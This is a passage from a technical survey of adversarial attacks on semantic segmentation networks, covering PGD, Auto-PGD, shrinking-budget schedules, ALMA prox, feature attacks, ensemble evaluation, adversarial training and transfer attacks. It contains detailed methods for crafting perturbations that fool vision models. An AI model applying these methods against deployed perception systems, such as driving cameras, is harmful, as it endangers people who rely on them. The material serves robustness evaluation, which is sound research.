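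Many attackers begin at a random point within the budget instead of at the clean image. In the example, an attack starting at δ₂ = −2 would land exactly on the peak after one step of 6. A real loss has many peaks, and different starting points may lead to different ones, but the effect on measured accuracy can be small. When Croce and colleagues repeated their full evaluation of one robust network with three random seeds, the standard deviation of its accuracy was at most 0.3 percentage points.

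### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified three weaknesses in ordinary PGD: its step size is fixed, it doesn't adjust to the number of steps remaining, and it doesn't adjust when progress stops. Their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), adjusts the step size automatically, so the tester only has to choose the number of steps.

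Each update first computes an ordinary PGD step, z, and then mixes it with the previous movement:

x_(t+1) = Π[ x_t + 0.75 · (z − x_t) + 0.25 · (x_t − x_(t−1)) ]

The last term is the momentum, which damps alternations like the one in the example. If the previous step raised δ₂ from 0 to 6 and the new PGD step would take it back to 0, the update gives 6 − 4.5 + 1.5 = 3, which is much closer to the peak at 4.

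The step size starts at 2ε, the full width of the permitted range, so the early steps explore widely. In a run of 100 steps, APGD reviews its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each of these checkpoints, it halves the step size if either condition holds:

- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint, and the step size was not reduced there.

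After halving the step size, APGD returns to the best point found so far. In the two-value example without momentum, the best point in the alternation is (8, 6). A step of 3 from there leads to (8, 3), with a loss of 15.5. After another halving, a step of 1.5 leads to (8, 4.5), with a loss of about 15.9.

In Croce and Hein's tests on image classifiers, PGD with momentum tended to level off at a lower loss than APGD over 1,000 steps, whatever its fixed step size. APGD with cross-entropy beat the best of six fixed-step versions on 32 of 43 classifiers trained for robustness. The average gain was modest, with 54.0% accuracy under APGD and 54.8% under the best single version of PGD. Most of the other 11 classifiers had gradient masking, meaning that their gradients give the search little useful information even though adversarial perturbations exist. On these, a fixed step of 2ε often worked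 best.

APGD needs a small modification to work with masked cross-entropy. This loss can fall when the attack succeeds, because newly misclassified pixels drop out of the sum. APGD would then count the lower loss as a failure, so Croce and colleagues applied the mask only when computing the gradient.

### Starting with a larger budget

Croce and colleagues found that attacks on segmentation networks sometimes got stuck even with APGD, whichever loss they used. Accuracy eventually fell to zero when they increased the budget, so the gradients did contain useful information. They therefore began the search with a larger budget and reduced it to the permitted one.

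For a budget of 8/255 and 300 steps, the attack first runs 90 steps with a limit of 16/255. It then clips the perturbation to 12/255 and runs another 90 steps under that limit. Finally, it clips the perturbation to 8/255 and runs the last 120 steps, so the final image stays within the original budget. Clipping shrinks the largest changes but keeps their signs, so the last stage starts from a combination of changes that already worked at a larger size. The larger limit presumably also lets the search go around poor regions of the permitted set.

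Croce and colleagues compared this schedule with two other ways to spend 300 steps: a single run at the final budget, and three runs of 100 steps from random starts. On a robust UPerNet at 8/255 and 12/255, the shrinking budget gave the lowest accuracy for almost every loss, with the largest advantage at 12/255, and the lowest mIoU in all cases. The evidence comes from one network, and there is no proof that the schedule must help, but it has become part of a common protocol. Matyasko and colleagues ran all their attacks, including SegPGD and CosPGD, with APGD, 300 steps, one random start and the shrinking budget, so that only the loss differed.

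### How little change is enough?

All of these searches fix the budget and try to make as many pixels wrong as possible. An attacker can instead fix the damage and look for the smallest perturbation that causes it:

minimise ‖δ‖∞, subject to at least 99% of pixels being wrong and x + δ being a valid image

A search for the smallest successful perturbation gives a separate distance for each image, so a tester can plot how many images resist perturbations up to any given size. A fixed-budget attack must be rerun for each budget to produce such a curve.

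The 99% threshold is a convention that allows for a few pixels that are very hard to change, but it is still demanding. An image may count as resisting this attack at 8/255 even though a perturbation of 2/255 makes 95% of its pixels wrong. Halmosi and Jelasity therefore also plotted their results for lower thresholds. The exempted 1% is still about 21,000 pixels in a full Cityscapes image, enough to contain a distant pedestrian whom the network labels correctly.

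Testers can convert smallest-perturbation results into fixed-budget results. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) ran smallest-perturbation attacks, reduced any perturbations larger than 8/255 to that size, and measured the remaining damage. This puts those attacks at a disadvantage, because they were designed to reach 99% error at any perturbation size, not to cause the most damage at 8/255.

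### The proximal splitting attack

DAG, a 2017 attack, adds up gradients until every pixel is misclassified. Its paper reports the size of the perturbation, but the attack does not minimise it. *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation* (Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed, 2022) introduces ALMA prox, which minimises the size directly. It treats each pixel's misclassification as a separate constraint, so a full Cityscapes image has about two million constraints.

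For each pixel, the attack computes

d = (u_y − max_(k≠y) u_k) / (u_(1) − u_(3))

where u_y is the logit of the correct class, and u_(1) and u_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. The value is positive while the pixel is correct and negative when it is wrong. A road pixel with logits of 2 for road, 1 for pedestrian and 0 for sky has d = (2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = 0.5. If the logits change to 1 for road and 1.5 for pedestrian, d becomes −0.33. Multiplying all the logits by ten would leave d the same, so a network cannot distort the constraint simply by producing larger numbers.

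Older attacks on classifiers combine the size of the perturbation with a penalty for failure and search for the right penalty weight by trial and error. That is feasible for one constraint but not for two million. ALMA prox uses an augmented Lagrangian, a standard method for constrained optimisation, in which every pixel has its own weight. It minimises

‖δ‖∞ + Σ_i P(d_i, ρ_i, μ_i)

where P is a penalty that rises with d, and the multiplier μ_i and the parameter ρ_i control how strongly pixel i counts. With both set to 1, the slope of P is about 2.1 at d = 0.5 and 0.56 at d = −0.33, so the correct pixel has almost four times the influence of the wrong one. During the attack, the multiplier rises for pixels that stay correct and falls for those that are safely wrong. A pixel's influence thus depends on its history, whereas the losses of the previous section depend only on the network's current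 output and, in some cases, the step number.

ALMA prox starts with all labelled pixels and gradually drops the most resistant ones, until 99% remain at the last step. Otherwise, the multipliers of a few pixels that are nearly impossible to misclassify would keep growing and enlarge the whole perturbation. The attack also multiplies all the constraints by a common factor, which it raises when fewer than 99% of pixels are misclassified and lowers otherwise.

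The l-infinity norm causes a separate difficulty. It depends only on the largest change, so its gradient usually affects a single colour value and ignores the rest. ALMA prox therefore alternates between two operations. It takes a gradient step on the penalties alone, then replaces the resulting perturbation δ with the p that minimises

½‖p − δ‖₂² + λ‖p‖∞

among the perturbations that give a valid image, where λ is the step size. This second operation is the proximal step. It looks for a perturbation that stays close to δ but has a smaller maximum.

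The proximal step calculates a cap β and clips every change to between −β and β. With λ = 1, the changes (6, 2) become (5, 2). The changes (6, 6) become (5.5, 5.5), because lowering the cap alters two values instead of one. PGD's projection also clips the changes, but the tester fixes its limit in advance, while the proximal step recalculates β each time. Rony and colleagues find β with a ternary search, which discards a third of the remaining range at each iteration and needs at most 29 iterations, none of which involves the network.

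On ordinary networks, the resulting perturbations are tiny, averaging below 1/255 for every model that Rony and colleagues tested on Cityscapes. In one example, a perturbation of 0.53/255 caused the network to misclassify over 99% of the pixels. An ordinary image file stores only whole brightness steps, so saving this image would round the perturbation away or change it. The result shows the network's sensitivity to its numerical input more than a practical way to alter image files.

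ALMA prox was much less reliable on an adversarially trained network. Croce's supplement compares it with APGD on 160 PASCAL VOC images, counting how often each attack fails to get 99% of an image's pixels misclassified at each perturbation size. The attacks performed similarly against an ordinary UPerNet. Against the adversarially trained version at 32/255, ALMA prox with 500 steps failed on 77% of the images, while APGD with masked cross-entropy and 300 steps failed on none. The smallest perturbation an attack finds is therefore only an upper limit on the smallest one that exists.

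### Attacks on internal features

Most segmentation networks consist of a backbone, which turns the image into a grid of features, and a head, which turns the features into class scores. Halmosi and Jelasity attacked the backbone's output directly. Their attack, CIRA, maximises the cosine similarity between the features of the perturbed image and a random vector z:

maximise over δ: cos(f_b(x + δ), z), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

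Here f_b is the backbone. The attack doesn't need the correct labels, because any large change in the features is likely to disrupt the class map. To target a particular class map, the attacker replaces z with the features of a real image that has that map, so the attacker can't choose an arbitrary one.

Halmosi and Jelasity's preliminary tests, in which the random vector worked best as a target, are a better reason to use it than their argument that, in many dimensions, a random vector is almost certain to have a low similarity to any given vector. They draw its entries from between 0 and 1, and vectors with only positive entries can be quite similar. For example, the similarity between their random vector and one with equal positive entries is about 0.87.

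A hybrid, CIRA+, gives equal weight to the feature similarity and the usual cross-entropy. Both attacks use Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each colour value separately, and apply a projection after each step. Halmosi and Jelasity also ran Adam with cross-entropy alone and called this attack PAdam. The table gives the mIoU of three PSPNets on Cityscapes after 120 steps of each attack.

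| Training | No attack | PGD | PAdam | CIRA | CIRA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDC-AT | 71.7% | 14.3% | 13.0% | 10.9% | 0.5% |
| PGD training, half of each batch attacked | 69.0% | 14.7% | 14.8% | 14.4% | 0.7% |
| PGD training, all of each batch attacked | 42.5% | 11.3% | 11.2% | 35.1% | 13.8% |

PAdam and PGD use the same loss and gave nearly the same results, so the choice of optimiser made little difference here. Adding the feature term to PAdam gives CIRA+, which made the first two networks fail almost completely. On the third, the feature term made the attack slightly weaker, and CIRA alone did little damage. Halmosi and Jelasity hypothesise that training on batches in which half the images are attacked leaves misleading gradients that hinder PGD in particular.

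Later results indicate that an attack can expose this weakness without using internal features. In 2024, Halmosi and colleagues combined ten attacks that all work on the network's output and reduced the mIoU of a DDC-AT PSPNet on Cityscapes to 0.01%. One of these attacks, PAdam-Cos, minimises the cosine similarity between the full set of logits and the correct labels.

### Computing cost

Nearly all of the computation is in running the network. Each step takes one forward pass to compute the output and one backward pass to compute the gradient, so the number of steps is a fair measure of computation when the network and image size are the same.

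| Search | Forward and backward passes per image |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 of each |
| PGD, as Halmosi and Jelasity ran it | 120 of each |
| CIRA | 120 of each, through the backbone only |
| DAG | up to 200 of each |
| APGD with the shrinking budget | 300 of each |
| ALMA prox | 500 of each |
| Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) | 900 of each |
| The ten attacks of Halmosi and colleagues | more than 2,100 of each |

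SEA, the standard evaluation that Croce and colleagues propose, runs APGD once with each of their three losses and keeps the most damaging results. On the 1,449 validation images of PASCAL VOC, this takes about 1.3 million forward passes and as many backward passes. Selecting the most damaging results is harder for mIoU than for accuracy, because the choice for one image depends on the choices for the others. Croce and colleagues use a greedy search that switches the attack for one image at a time whenever this lowers the overall mIoU. The search usually finishes within 5 to 10 rounds and adds almost no computation, since it needs only the pixel counts from the completed attacks.

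A single pass also takes a lot of memory at high resolution. Rony and colleagues report that computing the gradients of the logits for one full Cityscapes image took about 22 GiB with a large HRNet. They also report that recent attacks take up to a few seconds per image on classifiers, but tens or even hundreds of seconds on larger segmentation networks. Such searches are impractical for adversarial training, since an attack of k steps multiplies the computation by about k + 1. Adversarial training therefore typically uses two to seven steps.

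### When a search fails

Anyone can verify a successful attack by measuring the perturbation and running the network on the perturbed image. If an attack fails, either no perturbation within the budget does enough damage, or the search missed one that does.

Repeating the same search does little to tell them apart. In Halmosi and Jelasity's experiments, PGD and PAdam gave very similar results on the DDC-AT network that CIRA+ then broke. Attacks with different objectives are more informative because they are less likely to fail for the same reason. On the same network, the weak DAG attack found smaller perturbations than ALMA prox, which failed to reach 99% error on many images.

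Testers can also check whether the gradients are usable. One test is to increase the budget greatly. An attacker with no limit could replace the whole image, so if accuracy does not fall close to zero, the search is at fault. Another test is to rescale the logits. Croce and Hein examined a classifier so confident that its cross-entropy gradients were zero for almost every colour value, and PGD barely worked. Dividing the logits by a constant changed none of the classifier's decisions, but PGD then found many more adversarial images.

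Attacks that don't use gradients provide a further check. AutoAttack, the ensemble that Croce and Hein built for classifiers, includes an attack that only queries the network. SEA has no such attack, and Croce and colleagues warn that SEA may overestimate the robustness of networks with gradient masking. A failed search is more credible evidence of robustness if it passes all of these checks, but only a mathematical proof could rule out a more damaging perturbation.

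## White-box experiments: how far attacks lower accuracy

In 2018, Arnab and colleagues recommended certain segmentation networks for safety-critical use because of their "inherent robustness". They were comparing segmentation architectures with each other, and their attacks caused errors in all of them, even when limited to changing each pixel value by a quarter of a brightness step. Later researchers interpreted the study more broadly. Gu and colleagues cite it as showing that ordinary segmentation networks are inherently robust, and Matyasko and colleagues identify it as the source of the mistaken belief that these networks resist attacks better than classifiers do.

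In 2018, Arnab and colleagues took their number of iterations from work on image classification, which gave them 10 for a budget of 8/255, while recent evaluations use 300. Their search may have been weak, because on Cityscapes the single-step FGSM appeared to do more damage at large budgets than the iterative attacks. An iterative attack can reach the same image as a single step, so a good one should do at least as much damage. The comparison is not quite fair, because one of the iterative attacks pushed each pixel towards its least likely class, which is harder than causing any error. Arnab and colleagues suspected that the dataset, rather than a weak search, explained the result. At 32/255, FGSM left PSPNet with 2.5% of its clean IoU on Cityscapes, but 27.9% on PASCAL VOC.

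The same study showed that a test can overstate robustness if the attack doesn't account for the whole system. Transforming a perturbed image before segmentation, for example by changing its scale, made the perturbation much less effective. When the attacker included the transformation in the gradient computation, most of this benefit disappeared.

### Six losses with the same search

In 2026, Matyasko and colleagues published the most controlled comparison of attack losses. They ran cross-entropy, SegPGD, CosPGD, Jensen-Shannon, masked cross-entropy and their own TsallisPGD against seven networks at three budgets each, for a total of 21 settings. All the attacks used the same 300-step search, so only the loss differed.

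The table gives pixel accuracy in seven of these settings. DDC-AT and PIR-AT are adversarial training methods. Croce and colleagues built PIR-AT on a robust feature extractor.

| Network, dataset and budget | No attack | Cross-entropy | SegPGD | CosPGD | Jensen-Shannon | Masked | TsallisPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PSPNet, Cityscapes, 0.25/255 | 95.3% | 22.1% | 14.1% | 7.9% | 9.0% | 6.5% | 7.2% |
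| Ordinary PSPNet, Cityscapes, 1/255 | 95.3% | 3.9% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DDC-AT PSPNet, Cityscapes, 1/255 | 94.9% | 16.2% | 12.4% | 3.0% | 3.8% | 2.7% | 4.1% |
| PIR-AT UPerNet, PASCAL VOC, 4/255 | 92.7% | 89.0% | 88.7% | 88.8% | 88.7% | 89.2% | 88.7% |
| PIR-AT UPerNet, PASCAL VOC, 8/255 | 92.7% | 77.2% | 73.0% | 73.1% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 72.8% |
| PIR-AT UPerNet, PASCAL VOC, 12/255 | 92.7% | 53.1% | 35.9% | 34.6% | 38.4% | 31.5% | 30.7% |
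| PIR-AT Segmenter, ADE20K, 8/255 | 69.1% | 39.8% | 34.3% | 34.0% | 34.4% | 36.0% | 34.0% |

The ordinary PSPNet misclassifies practically every pixel when attacked at 1/255, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. Croce and colleagues list an ordinary ImageNet classifier that also fails, with accuracy falling from 80.9% to 0.0% at 4/255. These results do not suggest that segmentation networks are naturally more robust than classifiers.

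TsallisPGD gave the lowest accuracy, alone or tied, in 16 of the 21 settings. In the other five, all on PSPNets at budgets of 1/255 or less, masked cross-entropy lowered accuracy further, by up to 1.4 percentage points. TsallisPGD gave the lowest mIoU, alone or tied, in 13 settings, while CosPGD was strongest in four, masked cross-entropy in three and SegPGD in one. On the DDC-AT network at 1/255, for example, CosPGD reduced mIoU to 1.5% and TsallisPGD to 2.1%.

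Most of these differences are small. TsallisPGD lowered accuracy by at most 0.8 points more than the next-best attack. In Croce's tests, accuracy under a single loss varied between random seeds with a standard deviation of up to 0.4 points, so a lead of 0.1 points in one setting is weak evidence that an attack is stronger. The pattern over many settings is better evidence, particularly on the PIR-AT networks, where TsallisPGD lowered accuracy the most, or tied for the most, at every budget.

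The gap between cross-entropy and the newer losses is much larger, but it depends on the budget. On the UPerNet, it is 22.4 points at 12/255 and 0.3 at 4/255, where all six attacks finish within half a point of each other. At 4/255, few pixels can change class under any of the attacks, so how the loss weights the pixels matters less.

The search procedure can matter as much as the loss. Croce and colleagues earlier attacked the same UPerNet at 12/255 with their own implementations of CosPGD and SegPGD, using ordinary PGD. Accuracy fell to 56.6% with CosPGD and 45.3% with SegPGD, compared with 34.6% and 35.9% in Matyasko's experiments. When run with APGD and the shrinking budget, masked cross-entropy lowered accuracy to 31.5% in both groups' experiments. In the earlier experiments, the CosPGD and SegPGD losses therefore looked weaker than they were, probably in large part because the search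 was weaker.

Matyasko's comparison also omits the class-balanced version of masked cross-entropy, an important alternative for lowering mIoU. On the three PIR-AT networks, the mIoU that Croce and colleagues report for this loss is lower than TsallisPGD's in seven of nine settings. On the UPerNet at 12/255, the class-balanced loss reduced mIoU to 6.7%, compared with 9.7% for TsallisPGD, but it left more pixels correctly classified.

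### Taking the worst result over several attacks

An attacker who runs several attacks can keep the most damaging result for each image. For example, if attack A leaves 10% of pixels correct in one image and 60% in another, and attack B leaves 50% and 20%, each attack averages 35%. Choosing the stronger attack for each image gives 10% and 20%, an average of 15%. The combined accuracy is never higher than the accuracy under the best single attack, and it is lower whenever different attacks are strongest on different images.

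SEA, the ensemble of Croce and colleagues, combines Jensen-Shannon, masked and balanced masked attacks. On the UPerNet at 12/255, these attacks separately left 38.6%, 31.5% and 36.9% of pixels correct, and the combination left 28.1%. The Jensen-Shannon attack was the weakest on average, but combining it with just the masked attack lowered accuracy from 31.5% to 29.4%, so it must have found more damaging perturbations than the masked attack on a fair number of images. The separate attacks lowered mIoU to 15.1%, 10.3% and 6.7%, and the combination lowered it to 5.5%.

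At 8/255, one TsallisPGD run lowers accuracy to 72.8%, about one point short of SEA's 71.7%, with a third of the steps. The gap in mIoU is larger (39.0% against 34.6%). A single run may be enough for a rough comparison of networks by accuracy, but an evaluation that reports mIoU needs at least one attack that targets mIoU.

### A second look at adversarially trained networks

The first adversarially trained segmentation networks performed about as well on clean images as ordinary networks and also appeared to resist attacks. In image classification, robustness usually lowers clean accuracy, so Halmosi and colleagues suspected that the robustness tests had been too weak. In 2024, they tested 22 of these networks at 8/255 with their combination of ten attacks, four of which came from an early version of SEA.

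The next table shows their PSPNet scores before and after the attack. "Half" means half the images in each training batch were clean, and "all" means every image was adversarial.

| Training | Cityscapes accuracy | Cityscapes mIoU | PASCAL VOC accuracy | PASCAL VOC mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% → 0.0% | 66.3% → 0.0% | 91.9% → 0.0% | 68.9% → 0.0% |
| DDC-AT, half | 92.8% → 0.0% | 63.9% → 0.0% | 91.4% → 0.0% | 67.5% → 0.0% |
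| PGD, half | 92.5% → 0.0% | 61.9% → 0.0% | 91.2% → 0.5% | 66.7% → 0.1% |
| SegPGD, half | 91.8% → 0.0% | 59.7% → 0.0% | 88.2% → 0.2% | 51.6% → 0.0% |
| PGD, all | 83.8% → 51.5% | 32.7% → 16.4% | 79.3% → 39.3% | 24.3% → 5.4% |
| SegPGD, all | 83.3% → 69.8% | 31.2% → 20.3% | 79.1% → 46.2% | 23.3% → 5.9% |

Training on half clean and half adversarial images gave no robustness at this budget. None of these networks, including the DeepLabv3 versions, kept more than about half a percent of its pixels correct. A tester who chose the wrong attack could easily have concluded the opposite, because on the DDC-AT PSPNet for Cityscapes, the ten attacks individually left between 0.9% and 71.5% of pixels correct, while their combination left 0.01%.

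DDC-AT does help, but only against perturbations far smaller than the 8/255 used in training. In Matyasko's experiments on Cityscapes at 0.25/255, TsallisPGD lowered the ordinary PSPNet's accuracy to 7.2% and the DDC-AT version's to 62.9%. At 1/255, the DDC-AT version's accuracy fell to 4.1%.

The networks that trained only on adversarial images kept some accuracy under attack, but their clean mIoU was roughly half that of the ordinary network on Cityscapes and about a third on PASCAL VOC. The accuracy figures for PASCAL VOC also overstate their performance, because labelling every pixel as background would give 74% accuracy under any attack. On the foreground pixels alone, the two networks had clean accuracies of only 40.6% and 38.5%, and the attacks reduced these to 8.2% and 9.1%. Halmosi and colleagues write that such networks essentially predict and protect the background.

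### Small objects and mIoU per image

The PIR-AT networks did much better in the same evaluation. Halmosi and colleagues tested two, a tiny and a small version of UPerNet, which still classified 71.8% and 70.6% of pixels correctly on PASCAL VOC. Their clean accuracy was close to that of ordinary networks. But these scores and the usual mIoU measure little about how well the networks segment small objects.

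For N images and C classes, the usual mIoU is

dataset-wise mIoU = (1/C) Σ_c [ Σ_n TP_cn / Σ_n (TP_cn + FP_cn + FN_cn) ]

where TP_cn, FP_cn and FN_cn are the pixel counts for class c in image n. Halmosi and colleagues also computed the IoU within each image before averaging:

image-wise mIoU = (1/NC) Σ_n Σ_c [ TP_cn / (TP_cn + FP_cn + FN_cn) ]

Suppose one image contains a large bird of 9,900 pixels and another contains a small bird of 100 pixels. An attack removes the small bird from the network's output and leaves the large one intact. The dataset-wise IoU for birds is 9,900/10,000, or 99%. The image-wise IoU is 100% for the first image and 0% for the second, an average of 50%.

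The tiny PIR-AT network's dataset-wise and image-wise mIoU are close on clean images, at 72.1% and 74.1%, but fall to 32.8% and 13.2% under attack. The PSPNet trained only on SegPGD images has nearly the same image-wise mIoU under attack, 13.3%, but a much lower dataset-wise mIoU, 5.9%.

Halmosi and colleagues conclude that the PIR-AT networks protect large objects but not small ones. They checked this by looking at the predicted class maps. In one example, the attacks deleted several small birds completely, while a large bird remained mostly visible in the output of the tiny PIR-AT network.

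The evidence for this bias is fairly good but mostly indirect, because the main results do not break the scores down by object size. Lost small objects may explain only part of the gap, since image-wise mIoU can also fall when an attack makes the network label even a few pixels as a class that is absent from the image. That class then has an IoU of 0 for the image. IoU is also undefined for a class that is neither present nor predicted in an image, so image-wise scores from different studies are comparable only if the studies treat this case in the same way.

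### DDC-AT and PIR-AT as training methods

Xu, Zhao and Jia introduced dynamic divide-and-conquer adversarial training (DDC-AT) in 2021. It sorts pixels into groups during training and uses extra network branches to handle clean and attacked inputs. Training starts from an ordinary feature extractor and applies a three-step attack to half of each batch.

PIR-AT (Pre-trained ImageNet Robust Models Adversarial Training) is simpler. It takes its robust feature extractor from a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Croce and colleagues add a segmentation head with random weights and train the whole network on images attacked with PGD at 4/255, usually with five attack steps.

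PIR-AT and DDC-AT are usually compared on networks with different architectures. Croce and colleagues therefore applied PIR-AT to a PSPNet with the same ResNet-50 feature extractor used for DDC-AT. Under SEA on PASCAL VOC at 8/255, the PIR-AT network kept 50.6% accuracy and the DDC-AT network kept 0.0%, so architecture does not explain why DDC-AT failed. The PIR-AT network had a lower clean mIoU, at 68.9% against 75.9%. Architecture still contributes a good deal, since the newer UPerNet with a ConvNeXt extractor kept 71.7% accuracy under the same attack with PIR-AT.

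Further experiments varied the starting point, the number of attack steps and the number of epochs (passes through the training data). All the networks in this table are UPerNets on PASCAL VOC, and the scores are pixel accuracies under SEA.

| Starting feature extractor | Attack steps | Epochs | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 93.4% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
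| Robust (PIR-AT) | 2 | 50 | 92.9% | 86.7% | 50.2% | 9.3% |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 93.1% | 86.5% | 44.1% | 4.6% |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 91.9% | 86.7% | 65.3% | 22.0% |
| Robust (PIR-AT) | 5 | 50 | 92.7% | 88.6% | 71.7% | 28.1% |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 92.8% | 88.6% | 71.5% | 23.7% |

When training is short and the attack has only two steps, training succeeds only from the robust starting point. With five steps and 300 epochs, a network that starts from an ordinary extractor performs almost as well, except at 12/255. The main benefit of PIR-AT is therefore that it needs up to six times less training. This excludes training the robust classifier, but such classifiers are publicly available. The first row also shows that too little training against a weak attack can cause failure, just as half-clean batches can.

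PIR-AT lowers clean accuracy more on ADE20K than on PASCAL VOC, where the loss is less than one point. On clean ADE20K images, an ordinary UPerNet scores 75.5% accuracy and 41.1% mIoU, while the PIR-AT version scores 70.5% and 31.7%. Under SEA, the PIR-AT version's accuracy falls to 55.5% at 4/255 and 26.4% at 8/255. Croce and colleagues believed that their networks were the first robust ones for ADE20K.

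Other robust networks are harder to compare. Croce and colleagues cite a mIoU of 17.0% on PASCAL VOC at 8/255 for a PSPNet that Gu and colleagues had trained with seven-step SegPGD, but the test used only 100 iterations of SegPGD. The weights were not public, so Halmosi and colleagues trained their own SegPGD networks, and those trained with half clean images failed completely. The networks trained with EroSeg in 2026 have been tested only against short attacks, so their scores cannot be compared with results under SEA. Matyasko and colleagues still used DDC-AT and PIR-AT networks as their robust targets in 2026. They had no PIR-AT network for Cityscapes, and their most robust target there was the DDC-AT PSPNet.

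### Upper limits on robustness

The lowest of these estimates for the PIR-AT UPerNet at 12/255 is 27.2%, from Matyasko's combination of several fixed values of q. The network's accuracy against the worst permitted perturbations could be anywhere from 0% to 27.2%, unless a certified bound (a mathematical guarantee) rules out the lower values.

The half-clean networks certainly fail at 8/255, but the 71.7% for PIR-AT at the same budget could still drop. Halmosi and colleagues give that figure some independent support, having measured 71.8% for the tiny network with a different set of attacks and slightly different image cropping. But even their most successful attack was the strongest on only about 46% of the images, so a new kind of attack might well lower the score further.

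Accuracy at one budget is also a poor predictor of accuracy at another. The same UPerNet keeps 88.6% accuracy at 4/255, the budget it was trained for, but 28.1% at 12/255. The choice of metric matters just as much. At 8/255, the small PIR-AT network in Halmosi's evaluation classifies 70.6% of all pixels and 55.5% of foreground pixels correctly, while its mIoU is 32.7% dataset-wise and 12.9% image-wise.

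## Transfer experiments between networks

An attacker without the target's weights can compute a perturbation on a substitute network, known as the surrogate, and try it on the target.

A transfer experiment applies a perturbation made on one network, the surrogate, to another, the target, and compares the target's resulting score with two others. The clean score is the target's score on unaltered images. The control score is its score after a random change of similar size and shape, such as noise within the same budget or a patch of random colours. If a random patch lowers mIoU by 0.4 points and an optimised patch lowers it by 0.5, the optimisation contributed only 0.1 points. Testing the perturbation on the surrogate also helps, because one that does little damage there is unlikely to do more elsewhere.

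### DAG's transfer results

*Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* reported the first systematic transfer results for segmentation in 2017, using DAG, which attacks only the pixels that the network still classifies correctly. The surrogates were fully convolutional networks (FCNs) with an AlexNet or VGG-16 backbone. Two DeepLab networks served only as targets. As a control, the paper also tested perturbations with their rows and columns shuffled, which keeps the values but destroys their spatial arrangement. The table gives mIoU on 736 PASCAL VOC images.

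| Target | No attack | From FCN-AlexNet | From FCN-VGG | Sum of both | Sum, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN-AlexNet | 48.0% | 4.0% | 46.2% | 4.8% | 48.0% |
| FCN-VGG | 65.5% | 64.8% | 4.1% | 4.2% | 65.5% |
| FCN-VGG, larger training set | 67.1% | 66.5% | 16.4% | 17.6% | 67.1% |
| DeepLab-VGG | 70.7% | 70.2% | 45.2% | 44.0% | 70.7% |
| DeepLab-ResNet-101 | 76.1% | 75.5% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 76.0% |

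Shuffling removed almost all of the effect, so the damage depends on the pattern and not just on the size of the changes. Transfer was strongest between two networks with the same architecture, which the paper presented as evidence that perturbations are closely tied to architecture. FCN-VGG's perturbation lowered the score of DeepLab-VGG, which has the same backbone but a different segmentation design, by over 25 points, and that of FCN-AlexNet, which shares FCN-VGG's design but not its backbone, by less than 2.

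Perturbations also transferred from segmentation to object detection, mainly when the two networks shared a backbone. FCN-VGG's perturbation lowered the score of a detector with a VGG backbone from 68.9% to 56.3%, but a detector with a different backbone fell only from 56.8% to 55.2%.

The paper also recommended adding perturbations from different networks. It argued that these perturbations are roughly orthogonal, so each keeps its effect in the sum. This held for the networks that supplied the perturbations, but on the two DeepLab networks the sum was only 1.2 and 0.7 points more damaging than FCN-VGG's perturbation alone. The gain was larger for an unseen detector, whose score fell from 80.2% to 64.5% under a sum of four perturbations and to 73.9% under the best single one. But the sum was also larger in magnitude than the individual perturbations, so a fairer test would have compared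 it with a perturbation of the same size from a single network.

### An ensemble that uses feedback from the target

Cai, Tan and Asif (2023), in *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*, optimised a single perturbation against several surrogates at once. For a targeted attack with N surrogates, they minimise

Σ_i α_i · L_i(f_i(x + δ), y*)

where y* is the output the attacker wants, L_i is the loss of surrogate i and α_i is its weight. The weights start at

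α_i = (Σ_j L_j) / (N · L_i)

If two surrogates have losses of 60 and 1, weights of about 0.51 and 30.5 make each contribute 30.5 to the total. Without these weights, the attack would work almost entirely on the surrogate with the larger loss. Balancing matters for object detectors, where one surrogate's loss was nearly 60 times another's. It matters less for segmentation, because the surrogates all use cross-entropy and have similar losses.

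The attack then adjusts the weights α_i to suit the target, one surrogate at a time. It runs the target on the perturbed image, raises or lowers one weight by a fixed step, recomputes the perturbation and keeps the value that works best on the target. Cai and colleagues allowed 20 queries per image for segmentation, whereas attacks that rely only on queries often need hundreds or thousands. Their formula uses the target's loss to compare weights, so the attacker needs the target's class probabilities as well as its class map.

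The table gives mIoU on Cityscapes at 8/255. None of the ensembles includes a target network.

| Attack | PSPNet, ResNet-50 | DeepLabV3, ResNet-50 | PSPNet, ResNet-101 | DeepLabV3, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 79.1% | 78.3% | 77.1% |
| PGD on PSPNet with ResNet-50 | 3.4% (white-box) | 5.1% | 24.2% | 25.7% |
| Two surrogates, no queries | 5.1% | 5.2% | 8.3% | 8.7% |
| Six surrogates, no queries | 3.6% | 4.0% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
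| Six surrogates, 20 queries | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Perturbations generated on one surrogate worked about as well on a target with a different segmentation design, but a target with a deeper backbone kept about 20 points more mIoU. Using two surrogates removed most of this gap, even though all the surrogates had ResNet-50 backbones. Varying the segmentation design can therefore help a perturbation transfer to a different backbone, at least within the ResNet family. A single surrogate can also be enough, since an earlier attack by Gu's group used only one and reduced PSPNet with ResNet-101 to 8.0% mIoU in the same comparison.

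Queries mattered more in targeted attacks, which were designed to make the network label the largest region of the scene as an unlikely class. On PSPNet with ResNet-101, attacks using five surrogates gave that label to 23.9% of the region's pixels without queries and 69.1% with 20 queries.

### SegTrans: attacking fragments of the image

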